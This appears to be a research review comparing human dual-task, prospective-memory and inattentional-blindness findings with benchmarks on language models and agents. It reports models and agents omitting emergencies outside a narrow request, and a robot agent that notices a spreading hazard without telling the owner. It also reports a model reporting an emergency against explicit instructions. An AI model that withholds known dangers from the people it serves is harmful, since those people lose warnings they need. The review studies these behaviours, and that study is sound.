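
The first row gives capacity as a number of items, and the other rows give it as a fraction of that number. The effect of the row rule disappeared when the measurements were repeated. A single measurement of capacity can be 20% to 30% too low because a model occasionally loses count early, and both models had apparently lost count early under the row rule the first time.

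The grid rule reduced Gemini's capacity compared with counting alone (p = 0.03), but not clearly compared with the control of the same length (p = 0.24). The only secure effect is the drop in Claude Sonnet 5's capacity with the pointer chain, to between 62 and 64 items in all five runs. Claude Sonnet 5 can follow a chain of about 300 links when that is its only task.

So the loads most similar to counting did not reduce the count the most. Row counting, the most similar load, had no effect on Claude and cut Gemini's capacity by 18%. But Dai and Fan measured this only once per model, and the results for the row rule show that a single measurement is unreliable.

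This ranking is based only on the count. Claude's poor results on the grids suggest that the grid rule and counting may interfere with each other about as much as the chain and counting do, but that the interference lowers performance on the grids rather than the count.

Claude also stopped at 63 in one run of the reading control and at 64 in a separate repetition of plain counting. It may have a weak point around there that it usually gets past, and the pointer chain may keep it from doing so. The second task would then be causing real interference, but the pattern would differ from that of a shared capacity that shrinks gradually as the load grows. Dai and Fan conclude that their results do not distinguish a shared resource from other kinds of interference.

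Their attempt to repeat the experiment on three open models failed because the models solved the rule tasks in at most 7% of trials, so they weren't really doing a second task. In Qwen3.6 35B, the two controls alone cut counting capacity to 56% and 52% of normal. Without the controls, such a drop would have looked like severe dual-task interference.

### When similar text gets in the way

Similarity in the text has a much larger effect than similarity in the task. In another part of CogLoadBench, Gupta and colleagues had the model solve only a target problem presented with a fixed number of irrelevant ones, and changed only how closely the irrelevant problems resembled the target. For a target about Julia's scones, a similar distractor was about Julia's cookies and required different operations, while a dissimilar one was about Gavin's catches in a ball game.

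| Primary task | Dissimilar distractors | Similar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| Verbal chains | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Analogies | 52.3% | 21.0% |

Distractors on the same topic hurt accuracy most on the analogies, because each one demonstrates a different rule that the model can mistake for the right one. Accuracy on the verbal chains rose slightly with similar distractors. The question contains a name that appears only in the target chain, so the model can find that chain even when the others closely resemble it.

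Similar text therefore hurts a model's performance when it offers a plausible alternative to what the model needs, as the attention formula would suggest, but a shared subject alone is not enough. The effect also occurs with real documents and stronger models. With 19 other excerpts in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 49.5 on contract questions when those excerpts were random and 35.3 when they resembled the target.

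In a crossover experiment, a second math problem would add numbers and operations that the model may confuse with those of the first, while a second verbal task would add few. The controls therefore need to contain the second task's material, as in Emura and Sugawara's noisy condition. They did not use a verbal second task, but their layout would also work with a second sentence in place of the sums.

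### Why switching tasks is different

Some research on "task interference" in language models is about conversations in which one task follows another. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind CogLoadBench, gave models up to six examples of one task, with correct answers supplied, and then asked a question from another task. They compared the models' accuracy on that question with their accuracy when it came first in the conversation.

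When algebra questions followed six news articles with summaries, accuracy fell by 8% for GPT-4, 10% for GPT-3.5, 19% for Llama 2 7B and 23% for Mistral 7B, relative to each model's normal score. These results rest on only 99 questions. Mistral normally got 21% of them right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its 23% drop amounts to about five questions. When the final task was to judge whether a film review was positive, most of the changes were under 4% in either direction.

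The study also tested whether the similarity of the tasks predicts the loss. The researchers asked four chatbots to rank the earlier tasks by how closely they resembled the final one, then compared the ranking with the results for Llama and Mistral. The correlation was weak. Film reviews, the least similar to the algebra questions of the three other tasks, did the least harm to Llama's score and improved Mistral's. Three tasks are too few for a meaningful test, but the weak correlation doesn't support the idea that similar tasks interfere more.

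Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, extended the method to models that accept images. They compared a conversation about a different task with one about the same task, which means that part of the loss they report is the lost benefit of relevant examples. The table shows the average relative change after three examples:

| Model | From text to images | From images to text |
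|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | −30.4% | −2.9% |
| Gemma 3n | −39.9% | −5.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | −29.4% | +0.3% |
| Pixtral | −16.1% | −1.0% |

Overall, switching between text and images hurt performance more than switching between two tasks of the same modality. Qwen3-VL's loss was 14.6% when the modality changed and 1.0% when it didn't. Switching between reasoning and non-reasoning tasks made no reliable difference.

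Part of the loss comes from the style of the answers, so these results may look more opposed to the human pattern than they are. After text examples, models wrote longer replies to questions about images, but the scoring expected a word or two. For example, one model answered correctly but wrote "Yes, the leaves are large" instead of "yes." GPT-4.1 mini's average answer on one test grew from 1.7 to 3.7 words when multiple-choice exam questions came first.

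More fundamentally, the earlier task is over by the time the final question arrives, so the model no longer has to answer it or keep any intermediate result. The earlier turns can only distract the model or suggest the wrong format. In Sperling and Dosher's terms, this is not a combined condition, because each trial requires only one response. Similar tasks may help each other in sequence, since earlier examples show the model what kind of answer to give, but they may still interfere when the model has to do both at once.

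A small change would turn the switching experiment into a dual-task experiment. Before showing the film reviews, the researchers could ask the model to count the positive ones and report the total after answering the algebra question. A control conversation would contain the same reviews and algebra question but no request for a total.

### Pictures and words

The most direct counterpart of the human experiments would cross visual and verbal tasks in a model that processes both images and text. No such experiment appears to have been published. Two related studies show why one would be useful and why it would be hard to interpret without careful controls.

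*Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 models on a spatial n-back task, in which the model must say whether a position in a grid matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. The models were more accurate when the grids were given as text than as images. If an experimenter added a visual task and a verbal task to the same prompt, the visual one would probably suffer more because the models are already worse at it. The experimenter would need to set the difficulty of both tasks to each model's own limit, as in the 2002 experiments on people.

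*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that models were much less accurate when an image and a text disagreed than when they agreed, and that they tended to favor written words over other visual information. So the two modalities clearly affect each other inside these models. But the model had only one question to answer, and the conflict was between two sources of information for that answer, much as in the flanker test.

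A full experiment would also have to separate a task's modality (text or image) from its domain (spatial or verbal), since a grid written out as text is still a spatial problem. If two spatial tasks interfere even when one is given as text and the other as an image, they probably share a representation of space. If they interfere only when both are given as images, the more likely cause is competition in processing the images. Liang and colleagues' grids would suit this test well because the same spatial task already exists as both text and images.

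## Do models remember a standing duty while working on something else?

Models often neglect a standing duty when a request that needs an answer arrives at the same moment. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the main test, rarely did this, but more than half the time it also reminded users of problems they had already dealt with. A standing duty often makes people worse at their primary task, but there is little sign that it does this to models.

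Unlike most of the formatting rules in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, a standing duty applies only when a particular event occurs, and the model has to recognize that event without being prompted.

### What an intention costs people

In 1990 the psychologists Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel found a way to study prospective memory in the laboratory. *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes* describes their method, in which people do a demanding ongoing task, originally a test of short-term memory, and have to do something extra when a certain cue appears.

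In 2003 Rebekah Smith found that merely holding an intention slows people down on their current task. Her participants judged whether strings of letters were words, and pressed a special key if they saw any of six target words. McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues (2015), in *Dual pathways to prospective remembering*, report that people with the extra duty were substantially slower at the word task than people without it, and that those who slowed down most also caught the most targets. According to *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember* (2008), they were slower even when no target was present. Smith's theory is that people have to keep preparing for the cue, so they can't succeed without doing somewhat worse on the ongoing task.

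McDaniel and Einstein argue that some cues bring the intention to mind by themselves. Someone who is deciding whether "rake" is a word has to read it anyway, so if "rake" is the target, they may remember the intention without having watched for it. A target such as "any word beginning with r" is less likely to prompt the memory, because the task doesn't draw attention to first letters. In one experiment, the only target came after more than 500 words, when most people had stopped watching. They usually caught a specific word but rarely caught a target defined by a feature such as its first letter.

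People also react to a cue when they have no reason to look for it. Scullin, Einstein and McDaniel found that people slowed down at a target word even after being told that the intention was suspended until later in the experiment. In a subsequent experiment, researchers interrupted 82 people during a suspended phase to ask what they were thinking about. Nobody mentioned the intention before the first target appeared, but about 40% did just afterward.

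This kind of recall still takes some mental effort. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes experiments in which a moderately demanding extra task left it intact but generating random numbers disrupted it. *Distinct monitoring strategies underlie costs and performance in prospective memory* (Koslov, Bulls and Lewis-Peacock, 2022) calls slowing an informative but indirect measure of watching for a cue.

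### How TriggerBench works

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give reminders at the right moment in a conversation. Early on, the user mentions a fact that will matter later, which the researchers call the constraint. In one scenario, the user puts a cello in the trunk of a taxi because it is too large for the back seat. Several exchanges about other things follow as filler. The trigger comes when the user arrives and gets ready to leave the taxi, and the model should then mention the cello.

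Other scenarios involve deadlines, personal rules (such as a $50 limit on takeout orders), tasks the user interrupted, and security checks a developer has temporarily switched off. The researchers wrote 82 scenarios by hand, had a language model produce more, and kept 488. They discarded scenarios in which GPT-4.1 could guess the reminder from the trigger alone, as well as those in which it could not give the reminder when shown only the constraint and the trigger.

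The benchmark's 1,265 conversations come in three variants:

- Clean (488 conversations): the user still needs the reminder, and the trigger appears by itself.
- Overloaded (488): the trigger has the same wording, followed by a request, such as whether to buy flowers for the cello teacher.
- Negative (289): no reminder is needed, for example because the driver has already mentioned the cello. Only three of the five kinds of scenario have this variant.

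In the system prompt, the general instructions at the start of each conversation, Zhang and colleagues tell the model to watch for forgotten objects, approaching deadlines, broken rules and unfinished tasks. For the coding scenarios, they tell it to raise potential problems at the right moment. The model therefore has a standing duty, although Zhang and colleagues describe the reminders as unprompted and the user never asks for a particular one.

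GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained the reminder. On a sample of 104 replies, it agreed with each of two human experts at least 93% of the time.

### What an added request does

The last column of the table shows how often a model gave the reminder in the negative variant, where it was needless.

| Model | Clean | Overloaded | Needless reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 17.3% |
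| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 23.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 68.9% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, standard | 68.7% | 35.7% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 92.8% | 64.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 56.1% |

With the added request, GPT-4o gave almost two thirds fewer reminders, while GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort gave only 7% fewer. Reasoning explains much of this difference, since GPT-5.2 gave 28% fewer reminders without it. Reasoning tokens let a model process the duty before it starts answering the request.

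Zhang and colleagues compare the drop to dual-task interference in people, but limited capacity is not the only possible cause. In most scenarios, the system prompt's first instruction is to answer the user's question directly and concisely. A model that answers the added request and then stops is arguably following that instruction.

The request can also change what the user seems to want. In one scenario, the user stops writing a performance review to help a cousin with a math problem, and the model should later suggest returning to the review. In the overloaded version, the user asks for a template for a different report, so a model could reasonably conclude that the user has moved on. GPT-4o's reminder rate fell by 73 percentage points in scenarios about interrupted tasks, its largest drop.

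The benchmark scores only the reminders, so it can't show whether the duty made the answers to the added requests any worse.

### Better memory or more frequent reminders?

A model that mentions the cello every time will catch every case where the user forgets it. This partly explains GPT-5.2's high scores, and the system prompt encourages it by stating that a reminder is better than letting the user forget.

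To test how much the instructions matter, Zhang and colleagues changed them and reran 260 of the conversations. They told GPT-4o to give reminders at the slightest hint of relevance. Its reminder rate rose from 60% to 88% in the clean variant and from 19% to 65% in the overloaded one, but its rate of needless reminders also rose, from 12% to 47%. They warned GPT-5.2 that needless reminders would be heavily penalized. Its rate of needless reminders fell from 58% to 45%, but its reminder rate in the overloaded variant also fell, from 92% to 57%.

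Signal detection theory separates a willingness to respond from the ability to tell when a response is needed. The usual measure of that ability is:

d′ = z(reminders when needed) − z(reminders when not needed)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the clean and negative variants, GPT-4o's d′ fell from 1.4 with the original prompt to 1.3 with the new one, and GPT-5.2's fell from 2.1 to 1.8. These figures are rough because the samples are small and the negative variant leaves out two kinds of scenario. But they suggest that the new instructions changed how readily the models gave reminders without making them better at recognizing when one was needed.

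We can't do the same calculation for overloaded triggers because no conversation combines an added request with a problem the user has already solved. An added request may make models worse at recognizing the right moment, or it may just make them less likely to bring up anything else. If needless reminders became equally rare, the second explanation would be more likely.

### Does it help to ask for the reminder?

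Zhang and colleagues also tested scenarios in which the user asks for a reminder at the start, without revealing what the trigger will be. They ran this test on GPT-4.1, with every kind of scenario except coding. In each cell of the table, the first figure is without this request and the second is with it. The bottom row weights each kind by its number of scenarios.

| Scenario | Clean | Overloaded |
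|---|---|---|
| Objects and other changes of state | 57% → 100% | 25% → 60% |
| Deadlines | 59% → 81% | 35% → 51% |
| Personal rules | 96% → 99% | 65% → 87% |
| Interrupted tasks | 96% → 98% | 23% → 73% |
| All four | 75% → 93% | 40% → 67% |

Many of the original failures therefore occurred because GPT-4.1 did not treat the reminder as something the user wanted. It had enough capacity to give most of the reminders. Needless reminders rose from 18% to 27% for objects but did not increase for personal rules.

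Even when the user had asked for a reminder, adding a question cut reminders from 93% to 67% across the four kinds of scenario. That is a relative drop of 28%, compared with 46% when the user had not asked. The effect is clearest in the scenarios about objects, where GPT-4.1 gave every reminder when the trigger appeared alone but missed 40% when a question came with it. An unclear duty can't easily explain those misses, although the instruction to answer concisely still might. This is the best evidence in TriggerBench that answering a question interferes with remembering a duty.

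### Information that is kept but not used

When a model says nothing about the cello, it may have failed to find the earlier remark or failed to connect it with the user's arrival. Zhang and colleagues wrote 440 recall questions, such as "Where is the cello located?", to distinguish these two failures. They put each question at the end of the same conversation they used to test the reminder.

GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. But its reminder rate fell from over 90%, when the conversation contained little besides the constraint and trigger, to under 40% at 100,000 tokens. Reasoning didn't prevent the decline. The reminder rate of Qwen3's reasoning version fell from 96% to 44%.

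GPT-4o therefore still had access to the information, but it was not necessarily as easy to find in both tests. The recall question contains the word "cello", which helps attention pick out the earlier remark, while "I've arrived" has almost nothing in common with that remark. Wording made a large difference in the scenarios too. Triggers for personal rules usually repeat a word from the rule, and GPT-4o still gave about 90% of these reminders at 100,000 tokens. These triggers resemble the target "rake", which the ongoing task itself brings to people's attention.

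Psychologists make a similar distinction. *I Won't Forget to Do It If It's Important* separates remembering what to do and when from remembering that there is something to do. The recall questions test only the "what". A useful intermediate test would have the user ask, "Is there anything I should do before I get out?" This would prompt the model to search the conversation without mentioning the cello. If the model then remembered the cello, that would suggest it originally failed because it didn't search.

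Agents that use tools also sometimes fail to use information they have. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that agents failed to act on a correct fact in their context in 45% to 53% of cases. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) describes a single run in which a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 had instructions for using a store of relevant notes but never opened it in 114 turns. The agent still finished the coding task, so it may not have needed the notes.

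### Does hard math use up spare capacity?

Psychologists sometimes use performance on a second task to estimate how much capacity the primary task leaves free. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with the reasoning version of Qwen3. They took 100 pairs, each with a constraint and its trigger, drawing 20 from each kind of scenario, and inserted a problem from the 2025 AIME math competition before the trigger. They ran each pair with each of the competition's 30 problems, for a total of 3,000 runs.

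The more the model reasoned about a math problem, the less often it gave the reminder afterward. The reminder rate fell from about 76% for problems that took around 3,000 tokens to about 40% for those that took around 50,000, and its correlation with the logarithm of the average reasoning length was −0.91. Among runs with 30,000 to 50,000 reasoning tokens, the model gave the reminder more often after solving the problem (47.1%) than after failing (37.8%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reminder rate measures how much reasoning capacity a problem leaves over.

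Context length alone can explain most of the decline. All the reasoning stayed in the context, so a longer solution also put more text between the constraint and the trigger. In the main benchmark, the same model gave 93% of reminders in the original conversations, which average 2,500 tokens, and 62% when unrelated dialogue extended them to about 40,000, a loss of 31 points without any math. In the math experiment, a straight line between the results at the shortest and longest lengths gives a loss of about 33 points from 3,000 to 40,000 tokens. Reminders were less frequent at every length in the math experiment, but it also had a different mix of scenarios.

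The gap between solved and failed problems is also weaker evidence than it seems. With 272 successful runs and 143 failures, its standard error would be about 5 points if the runs were independent, making the gap only 1.8 standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the runs reuse the same problems and reminders. The successful and failed runs also aren't closely matched in length. On the same line, reminders fall by 6.5 points between 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, so length could explain much of the gap if the failed runs were mostly near the top of that range.

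Difficulty is another possible explanation, because failures come disproportionately from the hardest problems. Comparing successful and failed runs on the same problem would control for this. If a gap remained, confusion would be a plausible cause, since failed attempts may contain more abandoned ideas and contradictions that distract the model later. An experimenter could test this by putting either a clear solution or a confused one of the same length in the model's context, without having the model solve anything.

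A lack of spare capacity also fits the timing poorly. By the time the trigger arrives, the model has already answered the math problem and can start reasoning afresh. It had not run out of room either, since the math could take up at most 115,000 reasoning tokens of a context window of about 262,000. The simplest test would be to delete the reasoning and leave only the answer. If reminders recovered, the cause would be the reasoning text rather than the effort of solving the problem.

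### A cost in only one direction

The duty to give a reminder did not clearly affect the math. Qwen3 solved 88.8% of the problems when a constraint came before them and 90.7% when it received the problems alone. The 1.9-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.4 points. But the model attempted the problems alone only 150 times, so the experiment can't rule out a loss of several points.

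People can show the opposite pattern. In *Exploring anterior thalamus functional connectivity with cortical regions in prospective memory*, people were slower and less accurate at a memory task when they also had to remember to respond to cues, but making the task harder did not reduce their responses to the cues. For Qwen3, the duty had little effect on performance of the primary task, but the model gave fewer reminders after working on that task for a long time.

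The contrast is less sharp than these results suggest, because Smith's participants had to look for targets during the word task, but no trigger could appear while Qwen3 was working on the math. A closer human comparison is the suspended phase, in which nobody was thinking about the intention before a target appeared. People's performance on the main task may not suffer in that situation either.

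The measures differ too. In Smith's experiment the duty slowed people's responses, and a model's equivalent might be extra reasoning tokens. Qwen3 used about 19,000 tokens per problem with the duty, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the number without it. A better experiment would put the possible triggers inside a long task and record accuracy and reasoning tokens with and without the duty.

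### Agents that have to check for the right moment

The newest model in TriggerBench is GPT-5.2, and its conversations don't involve tools. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested GPT-5.4 and seven other models as agents in a simulated week with 80 steps. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity and selects any deferred tasks that are due, such as taking medicine at nine in the evening. It can also check a clock, email and other sources that may contain the cue. The main score combines hits, misses and false alarms:

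F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% without help and 79.1% when it could turn on periodic prompts to check these sources. But automatic prompts every 30 simulated minutes raised false alarms across the eight models from 199 to 489 and lowered the average score from 60.0% to 57.8%. With these automatic prompts, agents still completed only 15.8% of the tasks whose cues were hidden in sources other than the clock. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, likewise finds that after a reminder, an assistant can resume an action but still not finish the remaining work in time.

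These failures are weak evidence of dual-task interference because the ongoing activity is easy. For example, the agent might choose between pouring coffee and toasting bread, and neither choice is wrong. Agents missed tasks even with almost no competing work, which suggests that they struggle to decide when to check and when to act.

Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, reran PM-Bench with a system that lists pending intentions and separately assesses whether each one is due. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 70% of tasks on time with this system, compared with 43% when it had no memory system, and its false alarms fell by more than half. The list itself contributed little, since the F1 score fell only from 76.0% to 73.8% when the researchers made the system discard pending intentions at each new event. Most of the gain must have come from other parts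 of the system, perhaps the separate assessment before acting.

Reporting progress is a more frequent duty that working agents often have. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), agents solved problems for simulated telecom customers and had to end every message with a tag showing their progress. Of the eleven models that completed the full test, seven included the tag at least 93% of the time, and four included it at most about 10% of the time.

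Models that did report their stage still made mistakes. GPT-5.5 named the correct stage in at least 87% of reports before it acted and after it finished, but in no more than 12% while it was working. Its wrong reports usually named a stage it had already left. GPT-6 Astra was correct every time mid-task but only 48% of the time at the end, when it tended to report that work remained. It may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved, which would be caution rather than forgetting. Both figures for GPT-6 Astra ignore a formatting problem that made its tags unreadable to the scoring software.

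In a second test with scripted conversations, models more often left out the report or called a tool instead. A reminder at the end of the prompt raised the share of correct responses by at most 9.3 percentage points. After the work was finished and the duty had ended, most models still reported 90% to 100% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also ran the agents with and without the reporting duty, and those with the duty completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks. The rule for ending a session also differed between the two versions, which could explain some or all of the gap. In the version with reports, 23% of sessions stopped because a report was missing, so an agent could fail by forgetting to report even if reporting did not interfere with its work.

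## Do agents report what they see outside their assigned task?

Models and agents usually don't report what they see outside their assigned task unless someone asks for it. Much of this seems to come from how they interpret narrow requests, because the same models report the same observations when the request is broader. But narrow requests don't explain every case, since some agents still fail to mention a growing danger after their user has asked to hear about anything unusual.

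In the reminder tests, the system prompt gave the model something to remember. In most of the experiments below, nobody assigns a second task. For example, a coding agent might come across a security flaw when the company never mentioned security.

### The gorilla in the film and in the lung scan

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected in plain view while concentrating on a task. In the best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), viewers of a film counted one team's basketball passes while a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game. About half of viewers miss the gorilla, according to Hults et al. (2024). *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reports that 46% of viewers missed the gorilla or, in other versions of the film, a woman carrying an umbrella.

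The task makes people miss such things. In a similar film from the 1970s, only 6 of 28 viewers who were following the passes reported a woman with an open umbrella. After two practice rounds, 48% noticed her, and people who watched without a task always did. Simons and Chabris also found that noticing depends on the task's difficulty. These results fit a limited capacity, since a harder task would leave less of it for everything else. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, because viewers of another umbrella film noticed the woman about equally often whether the film stopped just after she left (33%) or ran to the end (35%).

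Experts can also miss things they were not asked to look for. Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in CT scans and put a picture of a gorilla in the last one. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 20 of them did not mention it, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule and 12 of them had looked straight at it. None of the novices noticed it, according to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. Real abnormalities can go unreported in the same way. When 50 physicians checked chest scans for lung cancer, two thirds missed a sizable breast mass and one third missed an abnormal lymph node, according to Radiology Business' *‘Inattentional blindness’ may cause radiologists to miss obvious abnormalities in diagnostic images*.

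People may see something and still not report it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes five experiments with more than 25,000 people. Those who said they had noticed nothing could still, as a group, report features of the object they had apparently missed. They also leaned toward answering "no", so even in people, inattentional blindness may partly reflect what they are willing to report.

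### An emergency next to the nodule

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) looked for the same effect in models. Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as trapped air compressing the heart and lungs. In some prompts, Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and in others for all clinically significant findings.

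In a second experiment, Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc over the lung in chest images. Shin asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial. The table shows how often each model mentioned the emergency or the star.

| Model | Emergency: nodule work-up | Emergency: all findings | Star: counting ribs | Star: describing everything |
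|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | about 100% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | about 100% | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | about 100% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | about 100% | 50% | 79% |

The figures for the nodule work-up are probably too low. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were also among the tested models, read only the first 1,500 characters of each reply, so they could miss a warning at the end. When Shin repeated the work-up requests three weeks later and had the judges read whole replies, the two OpenAI models mentioned the emergency in 19% to 20% of cases, about twice as often as before. The Claude figures may be too low for the same reason. Even at 20%, most of the gap remains.

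Shin also wrote 36 driving cases, in which the models had to report on the vehicle ahead while something else, such as a child entering the road, created a danger. The models mentioned the danger in 58% to 97% of these cases. Shin attributes this to the dangers being more conspicuous than the medical findings.

Shin later found that two of the twelve pictures in the image set were duplicates and two others were not X-rays. Removing them hardly changed the results.

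In another condition, Shin told the models to report the nodule and mention nothing else. All four then left out the emergency every time. Because the prompt forbade the second report, this result can't show whether two tasks interfere. The models did what the user asked, though leaving out an emergency may be unsafe in a hospital.

### False alarms and the model's gorilla

To measure false alarms, Shin showed the models 11 of the images without an added object. No model reported an object while counting ribs. When asked to describe everything, GPT-4o wrongly reported an object in four images, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two, GPT-4o mini in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Combining these false alarms with the correct reports gives a d′ between 1.4 and 2.3, so the models could distinguish images with an object from those without one.

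Raymond, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Looked but didn't see*, repeated the radiologists' test more literally, using still images and videos of lung scans with a gorilla in them. The models could spot the gorilla, but how often they missed it varied with the model's generation and the kind of stimulus. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than most of the others at telling whether a gorilla was there.

*Beyond the Task* (Rahman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment in more detail. During a search for nodules across five cases, one model mentioned the gorilla in only 1 of 24 runs, but models from the same family named it every time when they reviewed the slice on its own. Leading questions afterward were of little use, because they drew reports of a gorilla almost as often for control videos without one. A specialized medical program that marks objects in images did even worse, labeling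 a gorilla in 82% of the frames of gorilla-free videos. The paper concludes that any claim about what a model saw needs a false-alarm rate from matched controls.

### Capacity or instruction?

If looking at the nodule used up a model's capacity, more work on the nodule should lead to more omissions. Shin tested this with 24 of the cases by adding questions about the nodule. With no questions, the models reported the emergency every time. A single narrow question reduced the reporting rate to almost zero. Adding two more questions did not reduce it further. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from 0% to 88%, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero.

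Shin attributes this pattern to the scope of the reply. Replies averaged 189 characters with one question, 1,046 with three and 1,770 with the open request. The Claude models tended to mention the emergency again as their replies grew longer, sometimes as an explicit alert. But the number of questions changed along with the length, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A better test would be to ask one narrow question and require a long answer.

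Another hint comes from the run in which the judges read whole replies. The two OpenAI models completed the work-up in 88% and 91% of cases and left out the emergency in 80% and 81%. Both happened in 69% to 75% of cases, close to the 70% and 74% expected if they were unrelated. If the two tasks competed for capacity, omissions would be more common when the model completed the work-up. But so few work-ups were incomplete that this run could easily have missed a modest effect.

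The differences between model families also suggest that training matters more than capacity. On the same 24 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the emergency at most 9% of the time when asked about the nodule. GPT-5 never did, although it often used up its output limit on reasoning, which left only nine usable comparisons for the ordinary work-up. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, including 96% when the prompt forbade any other finding or safety warning and said one would count as a failure. In one reply it wrote that it could not "ethically ignore" the emergency. GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 both reported every emergency when asked for all findings, so the difference is in what they report without being asked.

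Shin does not regard instruction-following as a rival explanation, because an instruction also causes the blindness in people. Viewers miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes. But experimenters normally ask viewers afterward whether they saw anything unusual, and many still say no. Shin did not ask the models this question. Doing so would not be a perfect equivalent, since a model still has the image or text in its context and can check it again, while a viewer can't rewatch the film.

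Shin did not ask the models to assess the nodule and also mention any emergency, which would have shown whether they have enough capacity for both. Shin recovered every omitted finding by having a second model review the case, but that does not test whether one model can do both jobs.

### Twenty-four errands and a growing puddle

Rahman and colleagues included such a request in PERIPHERY-BENCH, a test in which an agent controls a robot in a simulated house and sees only what its camera shows. In each episode, the owner makes 24 requests, such as "Bring me my glasses." Meanwhile, the researchers plant four things that no request mentions:

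- A shortcut, such as an arrow on the floor that usually points to the room with the requested item.
- A trait of the owner, such as an enthusiasm for Harry Potter, with clues spread over several rooms.
- A hazard that gets worse, such as a puddle spreading toward a power strip.
- A decoy, such as a cat that moves around at random.

Each episode also has a version with the same house and requests but without the patterns. The arrow points to random rooms, for example, and the puddle stays the same size. Any pattern an agent reports in this version is a false alarm.

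Rahman and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each in a coding harness or similar software. In the standard setting, which does not ask for reports, each agent completed 15 episodes with a growing hazard and 15 without. Over the 60 episodes with a growing hazard, the owner received one warning, from Claude Opus 5.5, about a puddle and a power strip. In 13% of its episodes, Gemini remarked that a hazard was getting worse but did not tell the owner. The other agents never remarked that a hazard was getting worse.

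The agents used some of the information they passed. When the shortcut worked, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini and Opus went straight to the right room 14 to 26 percentage points more often. None of them told the owner about the shortcut, and GPT-6.1 Sol stated the rule anywhere in its writing in only 7% of episodes. The shortcut pointed to the wrong room on four requests per episode. GPT-6.1 Sol entered that room 59% of the time, compared with 34% by chance, and no agent mentioned that the shortcut had failed. Information can therefore affect what an agent does without appearing in what it writes. However, an agent may follow an arrow without having learned that the arrow is usually right.

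### What the agents could see and remember

The researchers also showed each model three pictures of the hazard, taken early, midway and late in the episode, and asked whether there was anything it would tell its owner. All four models reported in every chat that the danger was growing, but none did when shown only one picture.

This test shows that the models can recognize the danger, but it makes the task easier in several ways. The pictures come from a fixed camera, only the hazard changes, and the prompt asks for a message to the owner. During the errands, the hazard was in view on 51% to 81% of requests, from changing angles and with many other images in between. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the errands by showing a model the images that an agent collected, in order, and asking the same question.

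Memory does not seem to be the main obstacle. In the standard setting, the harness compacted the context when it reached 80,000 tokens. Rahman and colleagues repeated the episodes with a limit of 272,000, which cut the average number of compactions from 1.6 to zero for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.1 to 1.0 for Gemini. With the higher limit, GPT-6.1 Sol stated 7% of the real patterns while it worked, up from 2%, but Gemini's share fell from 27% to 20%.

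The extra memory helped more when someone asked the agents afterward whether they had noticed anything unusual or repeated. GPT-6.1 Sol then described 40% of the patterns, up from 18% with the smaller memory, and Gemini described 69%, up from 47%. Even with the smaller memory, these two agents recognized more than 80% of the patterns on a checklist, but Opus recognized only 24%. A tick on a checklist can be a guess, as the reports of gorillas in control videos suggest, so the answers to the open-ended question are better evidence. They indicate that agents often keep observations that they don't connect, or don't mention, while they work.

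### What happens when the owner asks

In the prompted setting, the first request also includes an instruction to let the owner know if the agent notices "any pattern or anything unusual in the house". This makes the experiment a dual-task test, with errands as the primary task and reporting as the secondary one. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the standard setting first, then the figure for the prompted setting.

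| Agent | Real patterns stated | Episodes with false alarms | Episodes with a hazard warning | Task success | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2% → 40% | 27% → 40% | 0% → 13% | 97% → 100% | 310 → 284 |
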